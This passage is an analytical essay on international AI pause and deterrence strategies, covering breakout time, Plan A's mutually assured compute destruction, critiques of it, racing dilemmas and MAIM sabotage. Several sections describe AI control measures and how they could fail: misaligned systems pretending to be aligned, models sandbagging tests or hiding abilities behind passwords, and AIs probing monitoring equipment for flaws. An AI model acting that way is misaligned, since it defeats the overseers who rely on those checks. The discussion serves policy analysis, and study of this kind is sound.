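The model also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat, though it may not be one. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes a leader that waits 36 months. But the original leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, in month 39.6, because the follower has nobody to learn from once it is in front, and its research is only about 13% as fast as the original leader's. The shrinking window is dangerous only if a country can use a temporary lead before its rival recovers.

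### If one defection can end the game

Some critics think a pause between rivals would fail even if nobody bought another chip. They start from the theory of repeated games, which explains how selfish players can cooperate without outside enforcement. Suppose the payoffs above recurred every year. A country that cheated would gain 0.7 in the first year and lose 1.5 in every later year, because its rival would stop cooperating. It would comply if it valued next year at least about a third as much as this one.

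That reasoning assumes that the two countries will keep dealing with each other. If the first country to reach superintelligence gains permanent control, its rival can never punish it, so the prospect of repeated future losses no longer deters cheating. Fearon's gunslingers have the same problem. The critics add that nuclear deterrence is no guide, because a nuclear attack is obvious within minutes and the victim can strike back, whereas a country might cross the decisive threshold in AI without anyone noticing. Each country also knows that the other faces the same temptation, which gives both a reason to cheat first.

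The critics' objection is correct if the response window is zero, which is the limiting case of Gan's model. When the window is longer, the victim can respond while the breakout is still under way, so the agreement doesn't depend on punishment in later rounds. But the monitoring required is 0.383 divided by the window, so it grows without limit as the window shrinks toward zero.

One reply is that a breakout takes time and leaves evidence. A country has to divert chips from monitored sites or run hidden ones, and it has to train a large model before it gains anything decisive. The critics answer that forbidden research can look just like permitted research until the last moment, so inspectors can never be sure that a country is complying. But inspections can deter a breakout without that certainty, and in the example a 32% chance of detection is enough.

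Uncertainty causes a different problem, which Gan leaves out by assuming that every finding is true. If inspectors often raised false alarms, a country could restart its programme in response to a breakout that never happened, ending the agreement by mistake.

Supporters of a pause also reply that a country gains nothing by defecting if it expects to lose control of what it builds. Under these payoffs, a lone breakout is worth five times the chance of survival, minus 0.8, which falls below the 2.5 from cooperation once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 34%. A government that put the risk at 50% would have no reason to cheat on a complying rival, even if nobody was watching, but one that put it at 20% would be tempted.

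The reply therefore holds only if every party capable of a breakout is afraid enough not to attempt one. The government most likely to cheat is the one that worries least about safety, and the others have most reason to fear its AI. Fear also becomes a weaker deterrent if the pause achieves its purpose. As researchers learn to control more powerful systems, the expected risk of a breakout falls, and parties become more tempted to attempt one just as the accumulated chips make it quickest.

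A government could regret letting a rival take permanent control, but it could also regret building the AI that kills its own population. Which regret is greater depends on how likely it thinks each outcome is. Some critics argue that because nobody knows the real probabilities, each country should defect to avoid the choice it might regret most, but this argument still relies on judgments about probability.

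### Breakout time as a design target

If a halt depends on having time to respond, its designers can decide how much time they need and set limits that preserve it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited the country's centrifuges and uranium so that its breakout time, the time needed to produce enough material for a bomb, would be at least a year. The United States later left the agreement for political reasons, and a longer breakout time could not have prevented that.

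A proposal from September 2026 would apply the same method to AI. Governments would set the limit low enough that a skilled and well-funded team would need two to three years to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI, even though this would rule out some systems that are safe in themselves. Under the proposal, a system counts as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or enable a biological weapons attack.

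The limit has to be lower than it would be for uranium, because AI speeds up its own development. The last fifth of the way to a dangerous system could take much less time than the fifth before it, so even a harmless model might put a cheat too close to a dangerous one. The estimates are also very uncertain. The two-to-three-year target is meant to ensure that the real figure is at least one year, which is long enough for slow institutions to act.

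Governments could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or by reducing how many chips anyone may hold. They could also allow a stronger model if countries gave up more chips. They would have to keep adjusting these limits. If someone published a more efficient training method, the authority in charge might order developers to delete their best permitted model and return to the previous one. Under a treaty like MIRI's, either of its two leading powers could veto such an order.

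By this proposal's own estimates, the starting position is already poor. At the current pace, AI might be able to improve itself without help within one to two years. Deleting the most capable models, such as GPT-6, would set developers back only to the level of the best downloadable models, which are six to eight months behind. Most of the remaining breakout time would have to come from taking chips away.

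## Plan A, a US–China pause with a planned restart

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a deal in which the United States and China hold back AI research for about a decade. They would also build far more data centres than they have now, although making fewer chips would be an obvious way to protect the response window. If the deal collapsed, each country could destroy the data centres the other had built since signing.

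Plan A is a story told year by year up to 2040, with supplements on topics such as verification and hidden projects. Its authors, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, call it a recommendation rather than a prediction. 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, gives the team's estimate that something like Plan A has a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

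### From a deal in 2029 to a restart in 2040

Plan A estimates that without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in about 2030. In its scenario, an American president reaches an agreement with China in 2029, and all new training runs stop for about six months. During that time, engineers refit existing data centres so that they can serve customers but can't do large training runs, and start building secure new ones for training.

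Development then resumes under a ceiling on AI capabilities. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba still train the models. Around 2035, the models match top human experts in nearly every profession, and the two countries hold them at that level until 2040.

Plan A chooses this level because, it argues, people could still confine such systems. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the safety case doesn't depend on trusting the AIs. The data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything the models did and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander says none of this would contain a superintelligence.

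Huge numbers of these expert-level AIs would work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could solve it in a few years, but someone would first have to make them trustworthy.

The restart comes when people are very certain that their AIs are fully aligned. In the story, governments then give AI systems the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. An intelligence explosion soon follows, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely past 2040, and Alexander would wait until 2100 if the trusted AIs advised it.

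Life still changes quickly during the pause. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, and the economy grows so fast that governments limit it to one doubling a year by selling a fixed number of permits for chips and robots. They pay the proceeds to citizens.

Kokotajlo also takes seriously a complete shutdown, called Plan S, and might prefer it if he thought an agreement could last for decades. Alexander gives several reasons to expect a shorter one. Arms-control treaties tend to fall apart. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might build a dangerous AI with them after somewhat more than a decade. Chips and methods would also keep improving until a university's equipment was enough to build one. He concludes that the countries should get what they need from the deal within a decade or two.

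Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about how to begin. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same, because a breakthrough could come while the two governments are still negotiating.

### What the four principles add to a pause

Plan A has four principles. The first is to buy time by banning intelligence explosions and letting AI improve at about the pace of recent decades. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence raises. A pause alone would also give society that time, but without the growing economy that gives governments and voters something to lose if the deal fails.

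The second principle is research transparency. Companies would publish the activity logs of their training data centres as the work happened, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Customers' conversations would stay private. Competitors could read the logs the same day and would have strong reason to report forbidden work, whereas under monthly inspections a company could start such work as soon as the inspectors left. Outside scientists could also check whether a company or government had trained its models to serve a hidden agenda.

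*total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this openness as the main way countries would decide what to regulate. Kokotajlo thinks it is also probably the part least likely to happen. Some of his co-authors thought more normal auditing would probably be enough.

The third principle, wide diffusion, should largely follow from the first two. If nobody can race ahead and everyone can read the research, companies in many countries will catch up with the leaders. This addresses the danger of domination, which a pause alone does not address. A six-month lead could become overwhelming during an intelligence explosion, but it matters much less when progress is slow.

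The fourth principle is reversibility. If the deal breaks down, the countries should return to roughly the computing power they had before it. A pause alone has no such provision, so any chips made during it would be available for a race.

Transparency makes reversibility harder, because nobody can take back a published method. To deal with this, Plan A has the participating countries, called the Consortium, decide which methods are too dangerous to use. Companies may study the banned methods but not build them into their models. A country that left the deal could use all of them at once.

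The project has played about ten war games that begin with the two countries interested in a deal like Plan A. These went much better on average than its games without one, though some still ended badly. In one, the players limited computing power without making research transparent. They learned little about alignment over several years. A new American government then removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. In another, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. The games are useful for finding weak points, but the results depend on what the players and organisers already believe about AI.

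### Holding each other's chips hostage

The means of reversing the build-up is mutually assured compute destruction, or MACD. It resembles the threats of sabotage that states might make against each other's AI projects without any treaty, except that here both countries agree in advance to make themselves vulnerable. It would work as follows:

1. Each country declares its AI chips and lets the other inspect the sites. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres.
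2. Each builds its new data centres in a third country that its rival can reach. In the story, the Americans build in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada.
3. The new chips run only as long as they keep receiving a code from the rival government.
4. If one country starts an intelligence explosion or stops publishing its logs, the other first protests and threatens.
5. If that fails, the other country withholds the codes and sends troops to seize the data centres. The staff would probably destroy the chips to keep them out of enemy hands.
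6. The first country presumably does the same in return.

In a breakout, both countries would therefore lose nearly everything they had built since the deal. They would keep a reserve of chips in cold storage, about as many as they had before it. If the total had grown 100-fold, destroying the new chips would eliminate about 99% of it.

Kokotajlo recommends both methods of destruction because politicians may distrust a switch that someone could hack, and a data centre on foreign soil is harder to fake. The foreign location also helps keep the peace, since a world war could easily follow if China had to fire missiles at data centres near Washington. He wants destruction to kill few people but be very expensive, so that no government would resort to it over a tariff.

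The host countries would have to agree. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi's survey of responses, quotes a sceptic who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada is chosen because it is a soft target. Kokotajlo replies that other countries would volunteer in return for money, part-ownership or access to the research. Hosts would also gain the power to destroy the chips, so everyone would have to trust the judgment of more governments.

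MACD does not cover chips a country has hidden. Plan A models a secret Chinese project that uses smuggled chips under a hydroelectric power station, and concludes that it couldn't keep pace with the open projects. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks 100,000 hidden chips could produce a superintelligence in two years should expect today's companies, with far more chips, to do it within months. That is a good argument for acting soon, but it doesn't make the hidden project less dangerous once a deal is in force.

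### How much faster a failed deal would race

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, argues that Plan A could make an intelligence explosion far more dangerous than it would be without a deal. He starts from the project's own figures, in which computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and about 100-fold again by 2040. Each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so the first 100-fold increase makes it about 25 times as fast, and both together make it about 600 times as fast.

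| When the deal collapses | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed of an intelligence explosion | Time for one that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | The same | The same | 12 months |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day |

The figures depend heavily on the fivefold estimate. In Gan's model of a pause, four times the computing power makes research only twice as fast. By that rule, the explosion would be 10 times as fast in 2033, taking about five weeks, and 100 times as fast in 2040, taking about four days. Either way, governments that need weeks to reach a decision would struggle to respond in time.

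Davidson also expects more and more companies and countries to become capable of such an explosion during the 2030s. Each would be tempted to go first for fear that another would. How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the deal. If extinction were already 99% likely, extra speed could hardly raise the risk. If the risk were only 10%, and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, a failed Plan A could raise it considerably.

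MACD is supposed to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that it would work, for three reasons.

Davidson first doubts that anyone would detect a violation soon enough. If detection took several days, the explosion might already be over. Or the violating country might copy out its best models and methods before losing its data centres, which would give it a head start when everyone rebuilt. Plan A's slow connections are meant to prevent such copying, though a government that controlled the building could presumably carry the models out. A government could also have millions of expert-level AIs look for flaws in the monitoring equipment. He suggests training AIs everywhere to refuse such work.

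He also doubts that the rival could destroy the chips quickly. A country planning a breakout could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Keeping that country's forces out of the host country would help. The problem gets harder when a third power catches up. If China could reach some European data centres but the United States could not, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them, and Europe and China could break the deal together.

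His greatest doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks can expect retaliation. Under MACD, the victim of a breakout has to act, and fear of retaliation gives it a reason not to. It can destroy the rival's data centres and lose its own, or it can hold back, keep its own and try to catch up.

Besides data centres, the victim would have to destroy the chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, so Plan A puts these in special zones that the rival can attack. By the late 2030s, these would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against controls on its chip exports, and he expects far stronger pressure against destroying most of the economy.

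China would have a further reason to hesitate. Under Plan A, it has more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040, but it would have only a tenth as much if both countries lost everything except their reserves.

Davidson suggests that one possible remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without asking anyone. That would prevent a government from backing down, but it would leave nobody to stop an attack based on a false alarm.

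Kokotajlo agrees that the costs would be huge and says they should be. He thinks a government would accept them to stop something that terrified it, and would otherwise negotiate. As an intermediate case, he imagines a new American president who favours AI, after real progress in alignment research. American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other countries aren't convinced, but they think things will probably be fine and don't want to wreck their economies, so the United States goes ahead while they hope for the best.

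Kokotajlo still prefers this to the present course, because people would have had several years to study the danger and criticise the companies' safety arguments. That's a fair reply if governments judge the danger roughly correctly. But his greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve a dangerous AI, and if they did so in 2033, they would have about two weeks to notice the mistake.

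### Freezing the hardware instead

Davidson would begin the opposite way, with governments banning new data centres and chip factories while developers slowly improved AI through better software. If the deal collapsed, anyone who wanted more chips would first have to make them, which takes a long time.

The main disadvantage is that AI is probably easier to control when chips are plentiful. Developers can then run very large models that write out their reasoning in words people can read. With fewer chips, they might turn to more efficient models that reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read. Kokotajlo adds that a safe method might need ten times as much computing power as an unsafe one. A country still adding chips could have enough after a year or two. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are riskier than larger versions of a familiar kind.

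Better software can also leak to hidden projects. Davidson would reduce this problem by tightening security and favouring methods that work only at a very large scale or on special hardware.

He admits he doesn't know which approach is safer, so he argues that governments should start with the one that is easier to reverse. If they regretted freezing hardware, they could build more data centres, but reversing a build-out would mean destroying machines that had become enormously valuable. This argument is convincing for chips. But Kokotajlo points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, so a country that started with software could not fully undo that choice either.

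The two positions are close. Kokotajlo said he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres and allowed more algorithmic progress. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a follow-up post, agrees that limiting computing power would address Davidson's concern and be easier to enforce.

### Two presidents and a dispute over continual learning

A second objection concerns disagreements between the two governments about what is safe, even when nobody has cheated. The scenario gives an example from 2031, which *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical post on LessWrong, quotes at length. A Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would allow an AI to pick up new skills while it works and could be very profitable. But regulators judge a model by testing it before release, and those tests would mean little if the model kept learning afterwards.

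Because the research is public, people notice at once. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban. The American president phones Xi, and they bargain, shout and threaten each other. Xi finally agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. According to the scenario, countries everywhere will therefore ban whatever most nations consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

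The critic objects that the deal is incomplete, because Plan A explains in detail how each country could see and destroy the other's chips but has no procedure for deciding how the chips may be used. Agreements normally narrow the range of outcomes that powerful parties can force on each other. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, is supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength. Plan A has nothing similar, so the critic asks, "Is the plan to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis?"

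The critic doesn't think the authors just forgot to specify a procedure. One that suited the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and vice versa, and both might reject one that gave other countries the deciding vote. There is also little reason to think bargaining strength leads to wise decisions about AI, although the Consortium repeatedly makes them in the story.

Kokotajlo replied under the post that the authors had debated how much structure to impose and still thought they had chosen well. He invited the critic to propose something better, and said that transparency and MACD would significantly improve the present situation even if governments had to improvise case by case. In the interview, he said that a dispute like the one over continual learning probably wouldn't justify destroying anyone's chips, and that governments would use ordinary pressure such as tariffs.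 He hopes they would gradually develop a more formal process with technical experts.

The critic answered that the lack of structure could prevent the deal from being signed. Leaders would be giving a rival the power to cripple their economy, a definite danger, in exchange for protection against an uncertain one. The rival might also use that power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States, it could gain by destroying both countries' supplies. An unstable American president might do the same on impulse.

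The critic also noted that a breakout is harder to recognise than a missile launch. Under MACD, the warning might come from a panel of experts who often disagreed with one another.

Kokotajlo is right that visible research would be better than secret research, even without agreed rules. But comparing the plan with the present doesn't answer the objection to MACD, which adds a danger that doesn't exist today. Governments could reduce that danger without agreeing on every technical question. They could decide beforehand who reviews a disputed method and whether work on it stops during the review, both of which the story leaves to a phone call.

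### How much Plan A would settle

Plan A addresses the cause of the danger more than a treaty that only stops training, because it has expert-level AIs work on alignment and spreads power among many companies and countries while they work. According to thezvi's survey, Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that this would succeed. He expects people working with AIs to reach wrong answers about alignment and proceed anyway. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a complete shutdown, which he believes has a chance of succeeding.

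The capacity to resume would grow faster than in any halt discussed so far. Until 2033, computing power would double about every five months, slightly faster than in Gan's example, where the two countries could sustain their pause for only 18.9 months. MACD is meant to make up for this, so the plan's stability depends on each government's willingness to carry out the threat.

Each country's motive to keep the deal is harder to judge. Both would grow rich under it, and a country that is behind would get an enforced tie. The critic on LessWrong doubts that China would see itself as losing, since it is only about eight months behind in AI and leads in electricity, robots and much else. Davidson worries that China might win the race if the deal failed, because under the deal it would catch up in methods and nearly catch up in chips. He fears that a Chinese victory would lead to a worldwide dictatorship,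 and Americans who share that fear might want to leave the deal before China caught up.

Authority is the least developed part of Plan A. Each country regulates its own companies, and Plan A expressly rejects a single global regulator to avoid concentrating power. Alexander describes the other members as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that the governments running the plan could always choose a version that gave them more power, for instance by dropping the privacy rules for customers. Kokotajlo replied that a group of governments, some of them democracies, would still be much less dangerous than one dictator.

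The missing procedure matters most at the restart. Somebody has to decide whether the AIs are safe enough to control nuclear weapons, and a government that disagreed with the decision could only threaten to destroy the chips. Somebody also has to choose the AIs' values. Alexander expects each country to give its AIs its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and he expects the AIs to then bargain over any conflicts. People would have no agreed way to reject the result, and the AIs would already have final control over the nuclear weapons.

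## A decisive lead and the rivals' threat of sabotage

Plan A would prevent any country from getting far ahead. Other strategists want one country, or a group of allies, to get so far ahead that nobody can challenge it. The leader could then stop dangerous AI projects everywhere without negotiating. But its rivals can see this coming and may wreck its data centres first.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the two main terms of this debate in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has a decisive strategic advantage if its technology and other resources would let it dominate the world completely. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Countries could form a singleton by agreement, without one dominating the others, and a project with a decisive strategic advantage could decline to use that advantage.

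*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a definition under which the holder can also keep its position indefinitely. Patell and Guest are unsure whether AI could give anyone such an advantage, because the holder would have to be nearly safe from nuclear retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists inventions that might help, such as sensors that reveal hidden submarines, systems that locate every mobile missile launcher, and missile defences that work. A country would probably need more than one of these, and all of them are speculative.

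### Ahead, in control and accepted

Being ahead in an AI race is different from being able to stop everyone else or having others accept one's position, though people who discuss AI races often conflate the three. The United States, for example, was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the US seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

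The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China in AI by four to eight months. That lead may help American companies win customers, but so far it doesn't enable the US government to close a data centre in China.

With a decisive lead, the leader could force a rival to close its data centres by threatening it, but the rival might reopen them as soon as the leader was distracted. A rival that accepted the leader's position would keep them closed even if it could get away with reopening them. Power alone can therefore produce a halt, but a settlement would also need the rival's acceptance, unless the leader somehow removed the cause of the danger.

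### The case for seeking a lead

Amodei made the best-known case for a lead in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, develop powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same offer than by competing. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the democracies with the upper hand. In his 2026 call for pacing, he still assumes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

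*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by the MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025), describes a more centralised version called a US National Project. In it, the US government races to develop advanced AI and to control AI development worldwide. The government might nationalise the leading companies, form a partnership with them or start its own laboratory, and it would absorb friendly projects and block hostile ones. Barnett and Scher oppose the idea, but they think a single project could apply the same safeguards everywhere and that fewer dangerous models would reach terrorists. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme of this kind, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

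*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of why a government might develop superintelligence even if it took the dangers seriously. Suppose the US is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead if the US holds back, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese domination. A government that considers those outcomes equally bad will choose the 10% risk.

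The choice depends on what else the government counts. If racing also carried a 15% chance of a ruinous war, its total risk would rise to 23.5%, and holding back would be better. Holding back would also be better if a treaty reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5%.

A national project also has a lot to get right. Barnett and Scher list seven tasks:

- staying ahead of other countries
- keeping advanced AI from terrorists
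- avoiding war
- overcoming any limits in hardware or software
- avoiding a misaligned AI that escapes control
- turning the lead in AI into a decisive advantage
- preventing the people in charge from seizing power at home

If each of the seven tasks had an independent 90% chance of success, the project would succeed at all of them less than half the time.

### What the leader does next

A country that gets ahead can keep racing, spend its lead on safety, or use it to forbid rival projects. It would first have to know how large its lead was. Barnett and Scher point out that a rival could train its models to perform badly on tests or to hide their abilities from anyone without a password. A spy who stole a model's weights could also quickly erase much of the lead.

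If the leader kept racing, it would probably have AI systems automate AI research in the hope of an intelligence explosion. This is the quickest way to turn a lead of months into a decisive one, but it leaves the least time to check the systems. Barnett and Scher expect that a misaligned system at that level could convincingly pretend to be aligned.

The leader could instead stop and use its lead to make AI safer. Barnett and Scher suggest that the US might halt at home first and negotiate an international halt while it was still ahead. Because halting would be a sacrifice, it would also help convince other governments that the US took the danger seriously. But the lead would shrink during the halt. The AI Futures Project expects that China, starting four to eight months behind, would need about a year to catch up because it could no longer learn from new American models.

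Forbidding rival projects without their consent would require a decisive lead. It would amount to a pivotal act by a government and would need the same permanent enforcement.

These choices compete, because a leader that means to forbid rivals has to keep widening its lead, and stopping for safety gives up the chance to do that. A government that promises to win first and be careful afterwards assumes it will still control its AI once it has won. MIRI, however, thinks that even a country that won the race and used its AI to dominate others would lose that power to the AI systems, immediately or eventually.

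### How the race could defeat itself

Advocates of racing to build superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. Katzke and Futerman dispute the case for racing, but they accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what rivals would do.

If superintelligence could cancel a country's nuclear deterrent, that country would have good reason to attack the project before completion. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope that the war stayed limited. Its position is that of Powell's declining state, which fights now because of the terms it will have to accept later. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the US to race without a serious risk of war:

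- Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do. But then they aren't racing, and the US has no reason to race either.
- The US keeps the project secret. This is unlikely to work, because rivals can watch its data centres, electricity use, suppliers and researchers.
- Its rivals think they might win. But then the race is close, and nobody has time for safety work.

Better security doesn't solve the problem. It can keep rivals from catching up by stealing the project's research, as the Soviet Union partly did by spying on the Manhattan Project, but rivals who can't steal the research have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which players who fell behind regularly turned to military force. That is weak evidence about real governments, which have more to lose than players.

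Racing for a decisive lead also makes loss of control more likely. If AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive lead probably requires a sudden leap in ability. Engineers would find control hardest during such a leap, because methods that worked on the last system might fail on the next, with little time to develop new ones.

Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners could destroy what the coalition was meant to defend. The company, official or agency that controlled it would have the same overwhelming advantage over American citizens as over foreign armies, so democracy would depend on the goodwill of a few people.

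Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table, as one would normally read it, reverses the last two figures, but the argument needs them this way round.) Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth

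2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*.

Holding back is better if *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11%. Verification could therefore be far from perfect and still work.

In Gan's model of a pause, by contrast, a country gets 3.2 if it races alone and 2.5 if both hold back, and only the risk of detection prevents it from cheating. The games differ on whether winning a lone race would be a gain or a disaster, and leaders may too. A leader who trusts his engineers and doubts that anyone would attack a nuclear power has little reason to accept Katzke and Futerman's figures. Patell and Guest note that researchers also disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is.

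### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI) also expect rivals to attack a bid for AI dominance, but they think the threat of attack could keep the peace. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, states deter each other's bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

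The name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because the victim could strike back. But in MAIM the threat applies much earlier. A state would sabotage a project before it produced a superintelligence, because afterwards might be too late. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe steps:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and hack their phones to find out what they are building.
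2. Hackers or insiders secretly tamper with training data or make chips fail more often, so the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks delete code or disable the cooling and power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres or their power stations.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to rely mainly on the lower steps. They think data centres are already vulnerable, even without an agreement like Plan A's MACD. Nobody can currently defend a building above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building underground could take three to five times as long and push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a foreign government could still bribe or blackmail the people inside. A state that seeks dominance should therefore expect any worried rival to disable its project, with or without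 a treaty.

To keep the standoff stable, each government would still have to tell the others which steps it was prepared to take, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. Governments would need enough cyberweapons to make missiles unnecessary, and they would build large data centres far from cities. They would also have to keep AI chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, which might not respond to threats.

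Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. The US and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972 for a similar reason, since a country that felt safe from retaliation might strike first. Finally, inspectors would have to tell whether a data centre was being used to pursue superintelligence or only to serve customers. AI inspectors might eventually do this by reading a company's code and reporting only whether the company complied.

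### An ending that depends on goodwill

Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the standoff to last for decades. They hope that AI will make countries richer, that trade will give leaders more to lose, and that relations will improve. Countries could then go through an intelligence explosion slowly and together, under multilateral supervision and with an agreed division of the benefits.

Hendrycks and colleagues would like the accepted risk of losing control to be close to three in a million. The physicist Arthur Compton set that limit during the Manhattan Project for the chance that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could calculate that chance, but nobody knows how to calculate the risk from a superintelligence nearly as precisely. Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify who would make the estimate, who would supervise the work, or what a country could do if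 the others overruled it.

Without answers to these questions, MAIM is an armed standoff with no agreed way to end it. The threat of sabotage may give governments a reason to negotiate, but they would be negotiating with rivals who had been hacking their laboratories.

### Red lines, visibility and escalation

A threat deters best if its target knows what will trigger it. Under MAIM, the trigger is a rival's belief that a project poses an unacceptable risk. Fully automated AI research is the clearest candidate for a red line, but companies automate research gradually. One government might see a new data centre as a bid for dominance while another considered it ordinary. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining thresholds among the problems that have no clear or final solution. A published escalation ladder would help, although it describes how a rival will respond more clearly than what will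 provoke the response.

A second difficulty, which Barnett and Scher point out, is that a project's security must be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see inside and do damage. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and recommend protection against well-financed terrorist groups rather than against the best national intelligence services. But a company has its own reasons to protect its secrets from foreign spies, and each improvement would weaken the standoff.

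Large training runs are hard to hide while they need many thousands of chips, but Barnett and Scher warn that this could change. Rivals might also have little time to act on what they saw. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a modest case, six months of progress would take less than three weeks. An intelligence service that needed a month to be sure of its findings would then be too late to respond.

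Hendrycks and colleagues regard the unpredictability of training runs as an advantage for secret sabotage, since an attack can pass for an ordinary fault. Secrecy reduces the diplomatic consequences of an attack, but a developer that doesn't know it was attacked won't take the attack as a warning and may simply start again. Another developer might mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage and retaliate.

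Barnett and Scher compare the main risks as follows:

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Lock-in here means harmful values or conditions that become permanent, such as a stable world dictatorship. These ratings are judgments by researchers who favour a halt but still credit the standoff with slowing AI down without much cooperation. MIRI adds that countries that had given up on dominance might keep building advanced AI for profit, and some of it could be powerful enough to escape control.

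Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are calling for attacks on foreign data centres. They say they are describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist, just as analysts of mutual assured destruction were not calling for nuclear war. That is a reasonable answer about missile strikes, but they also urge governments to expand their means of sabotaging AI projects, which goes beyond description.

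Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because it would be ineffective without verification and the threat of force. MIRI's draft treaty provides for both, including strikes on data centres, so the two positions are closer than they look. The main difference is that the treaty has written rules on complaints, inspections and the use of force. A standoff could develop into such a treaty. Barnett and Scher ask what might bring that about, and Hendrycks and colleagues list a joint off switch among the measures that could make MAIM more stable.

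### Winners who bind themselves

If a country did get a decisive lead, it would have to decide how to treat everyone else. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry studied a similar choice in *After Victory* (2001), his book on the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A state that has won a great war can dominate the others, leave them to themselves, or try to build an order they will accept.

Ikenberry argues that the winner gains acceptance by binding itself through institutions such as alliances and shared rules. The weaker states get some protection from being dominated or abandoned, and in return they go along with its leadership. The winner gives up some immediate gains, but it has to use force less often, and the rules may keep serving its interests after its power declines. Ikenberry sees the order the US built with its allies after 1945 as the fullest example. He thinks democracies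 can commit to such limits more credibly because foreigners can watch how they make decisions and try to influence those decisions.

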